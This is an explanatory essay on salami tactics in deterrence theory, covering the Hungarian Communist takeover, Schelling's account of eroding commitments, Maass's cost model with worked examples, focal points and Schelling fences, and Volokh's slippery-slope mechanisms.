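# Salami tactics: deterring transgressions too small to punish

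## What salami tactics are and where the idea comes from

Salami tactics are a way of gaining ground through repeated steps, each too small to provoke the response that taking everything at once would. The name comes from Hungarian politics of the 1940s, when the Communist Party wore down a much larger rival a piece at a time. The American economist Thomas Schelling later treated the idea as a problem in deterrence theory, which studies how threats keep an opponent from acting. Strategists now use the term mostly for moves in territorial disputes, such as China's patrols and construction among the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea.

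Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, introduced the tactic with the example of a child told by a parent not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts both feet in, which does not yet count as being "in" the water. The parent allows it, so the child stands up, with no more of their body under water than before. The child then wades at the same depth, and later goes a little deeper, arguing that the depth averages out because they are moving back and forth. Soon the child is swimming, and the parent is asking only that they stay in sight.

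All the child's arguments depend on the word "in", which the parent never defined. And whenever the parent stops to consider whether the latest move is really different from the one before, the child uses the pause to make another.

In deterrence terms, the child is the challenger, the party that takes the steps, and the parent is the defender, who must decide whether to respond. Each step is a slice. The parent's rule is a red line, a declared limit whose crossing should bring a response. But the rule has a threshold of response, the size a breach must reach before the commitment to respond applies. Here the threshold is somewhere above wet feet, though neither party knows exactly where, and it rises during the afternoon.

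### The Hungarian takeover

Mátyás Rákosi led Hungary's Communists to power, and on 29 February 1952 he told a party training course how they had done it. According to Rákosi (1952), in *How we took over Hungary*, the Communists won 17 per cent of the vote in the election of November 1945, while the Smallholders' Party, an alliance of the centre and the right, won 56 per cent. The Communists demanded the posts of deputy prime minister and minister of the interior anyway, and got them after some delay. By February 1946, according to The Orange Files' *The Second Hungarian Republic (1946–1949)*, the Smallholders held only seven of the sixteen places in the government, while the Communists and the Social Democrats had four each.

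Early that March the Communists formed a bloc with the Social Democrats, the Peasant Party and the trade unions, and brought more than 40,000 demonstrators on to the streets of Budapest. The bloc left the Smallholders in office but demanded that they remove the reactionaries in their ranks, and the party expelled 21 of its deputies. More expulsions followed, some of single members and some of groups. The next winter the Communists announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy and traced it to Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' secretary-general. The charge was baseless. When parliament refused to lift Kovács's immunity, the Soviet authorities arrested him themselves. The Smallholders expelled still more members, many of whom went to prison. Their prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, was on holiday in Switzerland when the accusation reached him, and he resigned there. Three days later the Smallholder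 president of the National Assembly fled the country. The Communists then pushed for new elections while the opposition was in confusion, and in June 1948 they absorbed the Social Democrats too.

The early cuts looked reasonable, and not only to Communists. *The Struggle in Hungary* (1947), a Spectator article hostile to the takeover and published in the week after Nagy's fall, still called the first demand for a purge of the Smallholders' right wing "no doubt justified". The Smallholders gave up their least defensible members first, which left other members as the least defensible.

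Rákosi's party claimed full control of the State Security Authority, or secret police, from the start and refused to share out its posts by electoral strength. TIME magazine, reporting the address in April 1952, joked that here Rákosi had insisted on the whole sausage. TIME counted the Interior Ministry as part of it, but in Rákosi's own account the party gained the ministry later, after the election. Force backed the party's gradual tactics. The Communists had the secret police, they kept the army at 12,000 men when the armistice allowed at least 65,000, and Soviet troops were in the country, which Rákosi admitted, in TIME's translation, made open armed revolt impossible. Hungary therefore doesn't prove that small steps alone can defeat a majority.

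It is also doubtful how much of this was planned. Rákosi was instructing party members, and had good reason to present three untidy years as a strategy. Mark Mazower, in *Dark Continent* (1998), suggests that the East European takeovers did not follow the logic some observers saw in them, with neat stages from genuine coalition to bogus coalition to one-party rule. He argues that the Soviet Union was hesitant before 1947, and cites the Hungarian election, which humiliated the Communists, as evidence. Vladimir Tismaneanu, in *Stalinism Revisited* (2009), writing after the archives had opened, agrees that nobody in the Kremlin drew up a master plan and that the countries of the region followed no single path, but he still sees a common strategic orientation behind the takeovers. That seems the best reading of Hungary, where the Communists knew the direction they wanted to go in and took each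 step when an opening appeared. The question matters less for deterrence than for history, since a defender can lose just as much ground whether or not the other side planned its steps in advance.

Rákosi may not have coined the phrase, though reference works often credit him with it. *Salami Tactics*, a word-history entry by Popik, reproduces the early citations in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The first is from June 1947, nearly five years before the address, when people in Budapest were saying that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. In one English translation, Rákosi says that "we" called the work salami tactics. In another, in *Salami and Reparations*, he says only that this was the name for it in those days. The historian Norman Stone has suggested that the phrase came from Zoltán Pfeiffer, whose anti-communist party the new government dissolved in 1947. All of this is consistent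 with the phrase having begun as a taunt that Rákosi later adopted, but the evidence does not settle its origin.

### Dividing the opponent and dividing the offence

In the address, Rákosi applies the name to the cutting up of the Smallholders' Party. He also describes a second technique, which he does not call by that name. When the Communists wanted something, he explains, they judged the likely reaction and asked for little at first, so that their enemies would have no reason to unite. They asked first for government control of the banks and only later for the nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry they began with the mines and went on to the big machine factories and the foundries, so nationalisation took four or five phases over several years. TIME merged the two techniques. In its version, Rákosi defines salami tactics as demanding a little more each day, and the banks and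 the mines are the examples.

They are different mechanisms. Purging the Smallholders group by group divided the opponent. Going from the mines to the foundries divided the offence.

A divided opponent loses because its factions don't stand together. Each faction that still feels safe can hope the attacks will stop before reaching it, and the factions already eliminated can no longer help. TIME's *Hungary Next* (1947) blamed Hungary's non-Communist leaders for neither making a united stand, which was their remedy if they had one, nor refusing to take office. They were defeated one by one.

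Dividing the offence works even on a perfectly united defender. The parent on the bank is one person with one rule, but still loses because no single step seems worth a scene. The parent needs a way to treat a series of small acts as one large one. An alliance can face both a divided defence and a divided offence when a challenger picks on one member and takes only a little from it. Schelling took up the divided offence, which is the harder puzzle.

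### How small steps wear down a commitment

Schelling's explanation starts from the vagueness of commitments, which is sometimes deliberate. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to a Communist attack on Quemoy, a small island held by Chinese Nationalist troops, depending on whether they took the attack for a prelude to an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). More often the vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can define a commitment exactly. Even careful statutes and contracts leave areas of doubt, and even people who guard their rights jealously will settle out of court or overlook a minor trespass because a lawsuit costs too much. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. If an East German vehicle blocked the Western lane on the Autobahn, it might really have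 broken down. So there is a threshold below which a commitment does not operate, and the threshold itself is usually unclear.

A challenger can look for the threshold at little risk. It stops a convoy or flies a plane across a border, and if it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident or blames a subordinate for acting without orders. The excuse takes away the defender's reason to retaliate and lets the challenger withdraw without seeming to back down, so a failed probe does little harm to its reputation. The defender may not know whether the incident was a probe or a mistake.

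If nobody objects, the challenger repeats the act or enlarges it, and the earlier silence becomes a precedent. Schelling compares this to rights of thoroughfare and squatters' rights, which people acquire by using land while the owner does nothing. The commitment itself changes. An act that the defender let pass last month falls below the threshold this month, and punishing it would look like announcing a new and harsher rule. One of Schelling's examples is the "volunteers" whom Soviet-bloc countries sent to intervene in trouble spots. Their presence did not quite trigger a Western commitment, but it made the commitment look porous.

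The process can continue because no sharp difference in kind separates minor breaches from major ones. If there were one, the challenger would eventually have to make a conspicuous jump. Without one, it can start with a breach too small to punish and expand it gradually, so that no single step is dramatic enough to trigger the promised response. Truce violations can grow this way. Schelling compares the process to loading a camel whose back never breaks under any one straw. The challenger can plausibly call one stray overflight an accident, but not a hundred. By then it no longer needs the excuse, because the earlier flights have set a precedent.

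The same logic applies to pressure that builds up over time without any new step. Schelling observes that landlords who want tenants out turn off the water and electricity and wait, and rarely use force. A blockade hurts nobody on the first day and does little more on the second, and there is no well-defined moment at which the damage becomes an attack. In June 1945 French forces were occupying a province in northern Italy that France hoped to annex, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman instead told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French gave way. Their threat covered expulsion by force but not a cutoff of supplies. Truman was trying to restore the earlier position, so aggressors are not the only ones who can get around a commitment this way.

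Salami tactics do not always work, and Schelling names two failures. In Cuba, the Soviet Union used them for a long time, apparently unaware that American tolerance was finite or hoping that it would grow with practice. This ended in October 1962, when the United States imposed a naval quarantine and demanded the removal of the missiles. Schelling is more tentative about Korea. The war may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would stay below the American threshold, and they may have misjudged the first American responses, which came before any ground troops. Korea is an awkward example because sending an army across a border is a large transgression. But in both places the challenger seems to have misjudged a limit that nobody had marked clearly. Uncertainty about the threshold encourages probing but can also make it dangerous, which is why Schelling saw some use in a country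 having a reputation for occasionally reacting to transgressions it could have ignored.

### A stricter definition

Schelling described the tactic without defining it. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines it for international politics in four parts: rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and the prospect of repetition.

Rivalry means that the same parties compete in the same arena over a long period, so each counts the other's gain as its own loss, and even a minor change matters because of what it may lead to. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which that side must then accept or try to reverse. For example, a state might extend a patrol route or put up a fortification. To reverse the change, the defender has to start a confrontation, and if that leads to war, the defender will seem to have begun it. Limited scope means that each change is small enough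 that the challenger expects no major retaliation. The loss annoys the defender but seems too minor to be worth reversing.

An isolated small grab does not count as salami tactics, because the term requires a rivalry and the prospect of repetition. Maass therefore excludes China's reabsorption of Hong Kong and Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the Caucasus, as isolated episodes. The repetition does not have to happen, however. Salami tactics are a policy, not an outcome, so a state that takes one slice, meets resistance and gives up has still used them. The challenger does not need to plan a campaign in advance either. It can have broad ambitions and take its chances as they come, which is roughly how the historians now see the Communists in Hungary.

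The Hungarian case that gave salami tactics their name fits this definition badly. The Smallholders expelled their own deputies under duress, conceding to a demand, whereas a fait accompli involves no demand and leaves the other side to react. The narrower definition is still sensible for disputes between states. Maass cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

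The harder problem in applying the definition as events unfold is that the prospect of repetition depends on the challenger's intentions. On the day of the first slice, an isolated grab and the start of a series can look exactly alike. The challenger has good reason to maintain that ambiguity by presenting its aims as legitimate and limited, which helps those on the other side who would prefer to let the matter drop. In Maass's example, Hitler justified the annexation of Austria by national self-determination, a principle that was already widely accepted.

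## Deciding whether to answer a small breach

A defender who cannot tell whether a grab is isolated or the first of a series must still decide whether to respond. If it does nothing, it loses a little ground now and perhaps more later. Responding means losing money, trade or lives, and it may fail or lead to war. Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* models this choice as a simple game, which explains why a sensible defender might leave one grab after another unanswered.

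### When a response is worth its cost

In the game the challenger takes a slice, and the defender either accepts the loss or retaliates. If it accepts, it loses the slice, worth *i*, and whatever further losses it expects to follow, *x*. If it retaliates, it pays a cost *r* and has a chance *v* of reversing the slice. It should therefore let the slice pass when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

that is, when the response costs more than the losses it can expect to prevent.

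Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole stake is worth 100, each slice is worth 1, and the defender loses 10 by responding, with an even chance that the response works. Responding to an isolated slice saves only 0.5 on average, so the defender should let it go. But a defender who repeats this calculation every time will let a hundred slices go and lose everything. The arithmetic is correct each time, but it treats *x*, the further losses the defender should expect, as zero. Responding is worthwhile once *x* is more than 19.

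A response that costs 10 is therefore not justified once 20 or less of the stake remains, counting the slice in dispute. A defender who waits until the situation is serious may find that too little is left to be worth fighting for. But a response that costs less than 0.5 is justified even against an isolated slice.

The size of *x* also depends on the defender's own plans. If the defender is confident it will make a stand after losing another 10, it expects to lose only that 10, so today's slice is not worth answering. But if it reasons the same way ten slices later, it will never make the stand.

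Maass assumes that a successful reversal saves the defender the later losses as well as the slice. That is sometimes reasonable, since a challenger who has failed once may give up. But if the challenger tries again, the later losses come anyway and a successful response saves only the slice. Responding is then worthwhile only if *v* times *i* exceeds *r*. In the example, *v* times *i* is 0.5 and *r* is 10, so responding isn't worthwhile however large *x* is. If success prevents half of the later losses, *x* has to exceed 38 instead of 19. The assumption can also be too pessimistic. If a response would deter the challenger from taking any more whether or not it recovered the slice, it would be worthwhile once *x* exceeded 9.5. A response's effect on the next slice therefore usually matters more than its chance of recovering this one.

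### Why answering is not yet deterring

A response can be worthwhile for the defender and still not deter the challenger, who has its own calculation to make. Taking the slice costs it *c*, and retaliation would inflict a further punishment *u*. Write *y* for the later gains it hopes for and *p* for its estimate of the chance that the defender will do nothing. It should go ahead when

(1 − *v*(1 − *p*))(*i* + *y*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*u*

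The left side is what it hopes to gain, multiplied by its chance of keeping that gain. The right side is what it gives up to take the step, plus the punishment it expects.

Suppose that in the example the challenger gives up 0.2 to take the step, hopes for later gains of 19, and is certain that the defender will respond. It has an even chance of keeping the slice and the later gains, which total 20. That chance is worth 10, so the punishment must exceed 9.8 to deter it. If the challenger thinks there is only an even chance of a response, the punishment must exceed 29.6. If it wanted only the one slice, a certain punishment of just over 0.3 would deter it. The challenger's larger aims make a response worthwhile for the defender, but they also make the challenger harder to deter.

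Maass combines the two inequalities into a third, *r* > *v*(*c* + *x* − *y*), and derives from it five conditions that favour salami tactics: retaliation is burdensome, reversal is unlikely, the step demands little of the challenger, the defender fears few further losses, and the challenger hopes for large further gains. The conditions are sound, since each also follows from one of the original inequalities. But satisfying the third inequality does not guarantee that the tactics will work. If the defender fears further losses of 25 and the challenger hopes for further gains of 19, the inequality holds, with 10 on the left and 3.1 on the right. The defender would still respond, because half of 26 is 13, which is more than 10.

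### Florida, Georgia and Ukraine

Spain was poorly placed to retaliate when the United States began taking Florida in the 1810s. Its American empire was in revolt, and in October 1818 the European powers agreed to deny Spain military aid. The steps required very little of the United States. In 1810 President James Madison sent a single agent to encourage rebellion in West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district. Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, with a force of more than 1,000, took every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. President James Monroe claimed that Jackson had acted without authority, while the secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, used the seizures to put pressure on Spain's negotiator.

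By then Spain had almost no chance of reversing its losses, and in 1819 it ceded Florida to the United States. In return it most wanted a clear boundary between the United States and Spanish Mexico, which would have limited its further losses. Six years later Adams told the US minister to Mexico to raise the question of moving that boundary.

Maass's other case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. In 2008 Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war, and its troops later moved border fences forward at night. In February 2014 Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms cut Crimea off from the rest of Ukraine and seized its parliament, airports and military bases. American leaders ruled out force both times. Russia faced few consequences over Georgia, but Crimea brought sanctions, which its prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, estimated had cost more than $100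 billion by the end of 2015. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions, though with milder effects, and judged Crimea worth them, which would mean that the prospect of a Western response did not deter him.

Inkstick's *Beneath the State Part II* notes that Maass's article appeared just before Russia's much larger invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The further losses that followed from Russia's seizure of Crimea were enormous, but that does not prove that a stronger response in 2014 would have prevented them. A full invasion is also too large to count as a salami tactic.

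Maass chose both cases because they fit the model's starting conditions, and in both the challenger kept what it took. Cases in which states did not use salami tactics were left for later research. The two cases are evidence that similar calculations can operate two centuries apart and under very different governments, but they can't establish how well the five conditions predict salami tactics, or whether removing one of them would have stopped Madison or Putin. Altman's comparison of faits accomplis with coercive threats is much broader evidence that states gain land by fait accompli. But a ratio of gains does not give the odds that any one attempt will succeed, and it counts small slices and large seizures together.

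### The case for conceding

Several theorists have found conditions under which concession is the defender's best policy, though it has had a bad reputation since 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia.

One worry is that any concession must lead to another until nothing is left. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, tested this with a model of two states that divide a territory over many rounds. In each round one state takes a share, and the other accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. The more land a state holds, the better its odds of winning a war in the next round. The challenger takes just enough each time to leave the defender barely willing to accept, so the defender makes a series of small concessions rather than fighting at the start, before it grows weaker.

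Where a series of small seizures ends depends on how much land affects the odds of winning a war. Suppose each side starts with 50 of 100 points of territory and even odds, and that a war would do the defender permanent damage equal to losing 5 points. If 10 extra points of land add only 5 percentage points to the challenger's odds, the challenger moves gradually towards 60 and goes no further. At 60 it would win a war 55 per cent of the time, so fighting is worth 45 minus 5 points to the defender, which equals the 40 it still holds. If 10 extra points of land add 20 percentage points to the odds, each loss reduces the defender's ability to fight faster than it reduces what the defender has left to protect, and the challenger ends up with everything, or nearly everything. Scholars of international relations call the first case defence dominance and the second offence dominance.

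The defender in Fearon's model accepts every slice, even when the slices lead to its elimination, because war would be worse. But war can break out when a small piece of land brings a sudden jump in military advantage, as the far bank of a river might. The challenger cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage, so the defender may prefer to fight first. A defender should therefore consider how a slice would change the military balance as well as how large it is. The model's main limitation is that it allows no response except all-out war. It leaves out responses that burden the defender little, like the one that made even an isolated slice worth answering in the earlier example.

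Another objection to conceding is that other potential challengers are watching. The standard version of this argument concerns a chain store with possible competitors in many towns. By fighting a costly price war against the first, it can persuade the rest that it likes to fight. Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), adds the assumption that resources are limited. A state that fights the first challenger may have too little left to resist the second, which can see this and attack. If even resolute states would concede in that position, observers have no reason to take a concession as a sign of weakness. Treisman argues that selective concessions slowed the decline of the British Empire, while Spain under Philip IV hastened its own decline by fighting for its reputation.

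The state must then also count the loss of protection elsewhere. If a response involves a direct loss of 10 and exposes another front to expected losses of 15, the total loss is 25, and in the earlier example *x* would have to exceed 49 for the response to be worthwhile. The argument is strongest when the challengers are separate. Treisman accepts that conceding to a single challenger who keeps coming back only postpones the fight, though the delay may help a state with other enemies survive longer.

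Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, model a single challenger that can make a small attack and then return with a larger one. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever the defender threatens, and many of those will stop there. Others attack only if they expect to gain from it. By waiting, the defender learns more about which kind it faces. If the defender is committed firmly enough to punishing a larger attack, the second kind never attacks, and punishing the small attack would achieve nothing. Letting it pass is then a sign of strength. If the commitment is less firm, a strong defender may have to punish the small attack to prove its strength, while a weak one lets it pass and suffers the larger attack.

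Their example of a limited challenger is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met little response and launched no larger attack in the next 49 years. They put Putin's Russia in the opposite category. But they classify both by what happened afterwards, which a government can't know when it decides how to respond. Their result also depends on the defender threatening to punish a large second attack, which a challenger using salami tactics avoids making.

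### What a small breach reveals

A small breach can itself be evidence of what a challenger wants, so waiting is not the only way to find out. In *Crisis Bargaining and War Initiation Before a Domestic Audience*, a dissertation that combines game theory, case studies and a survey experiment, Gurantz finds that minor incidents can reveal a great deal about an adversary's intentions under certain conditions.

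A challenger's expectation of a response could make responding rational, as a small extension of the earlier example shows. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the challenger wants only one slice and a 10 per cent chance that it wants 25 more. Expected further losses are 2.5, far too low to justify a response. But suppose the challenger expects a response anyway, with a punishment of 5. If it wanted only one slice, it would stay away, because it would risk 5.2 for an expected gain of 0.5. If it wanted 25 more, it would go ahead, for an expected gain of 13. When the defender sees the breach, it can therefore infer that the challenger wants 25 more. The defender's expected further losses rise to 25, and a response is now worthwhile, by 13 to 10.

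The expectation that the defender will do nothing is also self-fulfilling. A challenger that expects this takes the slice whichever kind it is, so the defender learns nothing from the breach about which kind it faces. Expected further losses stay at 2.5, and doing nothing is the right choice. Tolerating a breach gives up ground and also makes the next breach less informative, which is one reason tolerance erodes a commitment in the way Schelling described.

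Reading large ambitions into small incidents is also risky. Gurantz finds that governments can bait adversaries into minor incidents and use them to deceive the public into authorising a war.

### What a defender can change

A defender can prepare for the next slice by reducing *r*. Maass recommends planning a range of responses short of war, such as sanctions, cyber operations or a fait accompli of its own against some unconnected interest. The response must also have some chance of working, so a protest that cannot change anything is never worthwhile, however little it costs. In the example, a measure that costs 0.4 and has one chance in ten of working is worthwhile once *x* exceeds 3.

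Maass puts most emphasis on deterrence by denial, which makes a step unlikely to succeed, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm afterwards. Against the challenger who hopes for another 19, raising the chance of reversal from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the necessary punishment from 9.8 to 1.8. At 0.99 the step is no longer worth taking even without punishment. Maass cites NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, and thinks such forces work best when they strengthen the local defence instead of merely signalling that the allies would fight later. Denial also leaves the challenger to decide whether to escalate, whereas a fait accompli would leave that decision to the defender. Its drawback is that the defender must commit resources in advance, often to places of minor importance to it, which are the usual targets of salami tactics.

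Quick detection matters because the chance of reversing a breach falls as the challenger digs in. The rebels at Baton Rouge and the soldiers in Crimea took the local authorities by surprise. The quality of the evidence also matters. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a defender who sees only an imperfect signal of how much the challenger has taken, as when an installation on a disputed island might be civilian or military. In the model, a noisier signal raises the risk of conflict, even when each side knows exactly what the other wants.

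Wolitzky finds that when the two sides meet repeatedly, a defender with good enough information can deter aggressive claims if the challenger sees that information too. If only the defender sees it, deterrence fails for a large class of strategies. The challenger cannot tell when the defender has overlooked a serious breach, so the defender loses nothing by overlooking one and keeps doing it. This suggests that evidence a defender can show the challenger deters better than equally good evidence it has to keep secret.

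An alliance also has to decide how many members must agree before it acts. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) compares voting rules for a hypothetical coalition of four, in which each member is more likely to vote for retaliation if an attack is real than if the alarm is false. Requiring fewer votes makes retaliation more credible but also makes mistaken retaliation more likely. Requiring two votes out of four usually gave the best balance. Under that rule, averaged over 13 sets of invented probabilities, the coalition retaliated after 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms.

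Aambø does not model the size of an attack, so these results do not show how a coalition would answer a small one. The same formula gives a rough guess if we assume that members are less willing to act against a smaller attack. Suppose each member's probability of voting to retaliate falls from 85 to 60 per cent. The chance of retaliation then falls from 99 to 82 per cent under the two-vote rule, and from 52 to 13 per cent under unanimity, the rule NATO uses for shared policies. Deterring the challenger who hopes for another 19 would take a punishment of about 14 under the two-vote rule and about 143 under unanimity. The calculation treats the votes as independent, which Aambø concedes is unrealistic, because allies share intelligence and influence one another. Still, a coalition that needs every vote probably invites small attacks.

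The easiest change a defender can make is to add up breaches instead of judging each one alone, but it has to be clear about why. Earlier slices matter as evidence of how many more will follow, and they matter when one response could reverse several at once. Ground that the defender can no longer recover is not in itself a reason to lose 10 by responding to the next slice. A response with an even chance of recovering 21 slices is worth 10.5, more than the 10 the defender loses by responding, so it is justified without any forecast of the challenger's plans. But the defender cannot simply wait for the total to reach 21, because the challenger will meanwhile fortify the first slices and reduce the chance of recovering them to below one half.

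## Drawing a line that small steps cannot get round

A defender that adds up small breaches still has to choose which one to act on. If it lets twenty pass and responds to the twenty-first, the challenger can fairly ask what was special about that one. The defender can answer much more easily if the line lies where both sides already see a difference.

Schelling called such a place a focal point, meaning an option that people expect one another to settle on because it stands out. Schelling (1980), in *Bargaining, Communication, Limited War*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, applies the idea to negotiation. Both parties usually know that they would each accept any of a range of outcomes rather than fail to agree. Neither has an obvious reason to stop conceding at any particular point in that range, so each tries to guess where the other expects it to stop. Someone who has demanded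 60 per cent can come down to 50 and hold there, but someone who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. Similarly, troops who retreat to a river can assume the enemy expects them to make a stand there. The defender can at least ask "If not here, where?", even though the merits of stopping at a focal point may be weak.

A small step across a focal point therefore matters more than an equal step elsewhere. The defender loses no more in going from 50 to 49 than from 58 to 57, but afterwards neither side can name a later place where the retreat would stop. The defender should then expect greater further losses, so a response may be worthwhile even though the slice is small.

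### None and a few

Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the passage of *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling contrasts "no nuclears" with "some nuclears". A rule against any use of nuclear weapons avoids the questions that a partial limit raises. If ten are allowed, why not eleven, or a hundred? If they are allowed only against troops in the field, how close to a village can one fall? Once a single bridge seems important enough to justify a nuclear weapon, a second target will soon seem almost as important. Similarly, a rule in the Second World War allowing only defending forces to use poison gas might have made sense, but neither side could count on the other to think of the same rule without negotiating.

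The line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not match a clear division in destructive power. Schelling (2005) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that by about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional ones. John Foster Dulles had called the distinction false in 1953 and wanted to break it down. The line held anyway, because people recognised it and knew that others did too. In 1964 President Johnson cited nineteen years without nuclear use as part of the reason why any use would be a political decision of the highest order.

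Holding a line like this means refusing even crossings that would do little harm, which can mean giving up real benefits. The neutron bomb was a small weapon designed to kill by radiation with comparatively little blast. Its opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that this would make the next use of nuclear weapons easier. American arms controllers and energy analysts also dismissed a 1970s proposal to generate electricity from tiny thermonuclear explosions underground, and apparently saw no need to argue about it.

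They also show that someone who wants to erode such a line will look for the exception that is easiest to defend, ideally when little is at stake. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that when Dulles and Admiral Radford discussed using atomic bombs to save the French at Dien Bien Phu, they were thinking partly of making later use of the bomb internationally acceptable. The Hungarian Communists had likewise begun by targeting the Smallholders who were hardest to defend.

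Fear of retaliation could explain much of the sixty years of nuclear non-use, so that record doesn't prove that the focal point was responsible. The Soviet war in Afghanistan is better evidence, because the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat without using nuclear weapons against a resistance that had none. Schelling did not claim to know whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered from a single breach.

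### When the defender changes

The defender's aims stay the same in these examples, but they change in a popular thought experiment about slippery slopes. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he is a pacifist and doesn't want people to die. But he would take a pill that made him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives. He can then have another million for each further pill.

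Gandhi might decide beforehand that five pills are safe and six are not. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he has already taken five. He cares slightly less about pacifism, and he is as comfortable with falling to 90 per cent as the original Gandhi was with falling to 95. At 90 per cent he will accept 85. If every version of him tolerates a loss of five points, he ends up with a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill.

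Gandhi could refuse the first pill. That is the clearest line, for the same reason that "no nuclear weapons" is clear, but he would be turning down five million dollars that he could safely have taken. Or he could set a limit of five pills and bind himself to it. Such a limit is usually called a Schelling fence, a focal point on a slippery slope that people defend because no later stopping place would be easier to defend. He might swear an oath. If he doesn't trust his later self to keep it, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill.

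The fence stays at five pills because Gandhi's friend, who has taken none, must ignore anything Gandhi says later. Five is not much of a focal point in itself, and Gandhi at 95 per cent will want to move the fence to ten and can swear a new oath as solemn as the first. Governments have tried something similar. According to *The Art of Commitment*, a Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false.

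A fence also changes the choice a person faces. Someone playing a computer game the night before work can justify another ten minutes at midnight, and again at 12:10. If they have already decided to stop at midnight, they can see the choice as one between stopping then and probably playing all night, because no later time would be easier to stick to.

Gandhi's problem differs from the one posed by an outside rival. To deter a rival, a defender must convince it that a response will follow, but may want to keep some discretion over what the response will be. A defender whose own values are shifting has to take discretion away from its later self. Many defenders need to do both, because their officials and voters get used to each change while the rival keeps pushing.

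### Why voters and courts let small steps pass

A society can also slide down a slippery slope without anyone's values changing. The law review article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as a case in which a decision you might like makes it more likely that others will take a decision you oppose. A sound distinction between the two decisions guards against this only if other voters, legislators and judges are likely to draw it.

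Voters may let small steps pass because of what Volokh calls small change tolerance. Suppose a legislator proposes a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban will greatly affect crime or gun rights. Most voters have better things to do than study it, so they ignore it or follow politicians and newspapers they generally trust. Anyone who campaigns hard against it looks like an extremist. Journalists prefer new stories and lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. Each of these reactions is reasonable, but together they let through a series of changes that voters would have rejected as a single proposal.

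Courts can also extend rules in small steps. Legal rules are vague at the edges, so most observers will think a judge who extends one slightly is following precedent. Other judges have many cases to decide and save their objections for larger mistakes. If earlier courts imposed liability in four fairly similar situations, the next judge may assume that liability applies to everything in between. A precedent very different from the others would attract more scrutiny.

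Small change tolerance favors only those small changes that have influential or unusually committed supporters. Volokh illustrates it mainly with hypothetical cases, which show how a slide could happen but not how often it does.

He also shows how a small measure can change the makeup of the electorate. Suppose half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half support it by 75 to 25. The ban fails, with 52.5 per cent against. A costly training requirement then gradually reduces gun owners to 40 per cent of voters. Each group still splits as it did before, but total opposition has fallen to 47 per cent, so the ban can pass.

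One remedy is to presume against small changes in sensitive areas unless their benefits are large, but this blocks some good measures. A firm constitutional limit on more extreme measures can reduce that loss, because people who trust the courts to stop a total ban have less reason to resist a modest regulation.

Voters may also notice a small step and let it pass because it harms somebody else. Imagine a country where 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion, and the rest belong to 51 religions with 1 per cent each. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists accepts a ban on them, and then accepts bans on Sikhs and Jains. The atheists now outnumber the remaining believers by 49 to 48 and can ban Zoroastrianism too. The believers would have been safer defending every religion, including those they despised. They disagree about which religions deserve protection, so "no bans" may be the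 only line they can all recognise without a long negotiation. But an exception need not lead to others if it is equally easy to recognise. Some European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without much public alarm about what might be banned next.

### Seeing the same breach

A focal point is of little use unless both sides can see when someone crosses it. Wolitzky uses a repeated game to explain why. In each round, the challenger claims a share of something valuable, and the defender receives an imperfect signal of the share's size. The defender can accept the claim, or reject it and start a conflict in which both get nothing.

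If both sides see the signal, they can sustain the following rule. The challenger claims an agreed share, say 30 per cent, and the defender accepts unless the signal is above a fixed cutoff. Above it, the defender must reject, and a public lottery determines whether the conflict becomes permanent. If the defender accepts anyway, permanent conflict is certain. The defender would otherwise be tempted to accept, because keeping 70 per cent is better than a fight, but under this rule accepting leaves it worse off than rejecting. Wolitzky proves that such rules can support almost any division, with very little lost to conflict, if high signals are strong enough evidence of large claims and both sides care enough about the future.

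When the rule works, the challenger keeps to its share, so every signal above the cutoff is a false alarm. The defender can work this out but must respond anyway, because if it excused false alarms, it would also have to excuse real breaches that look the same.

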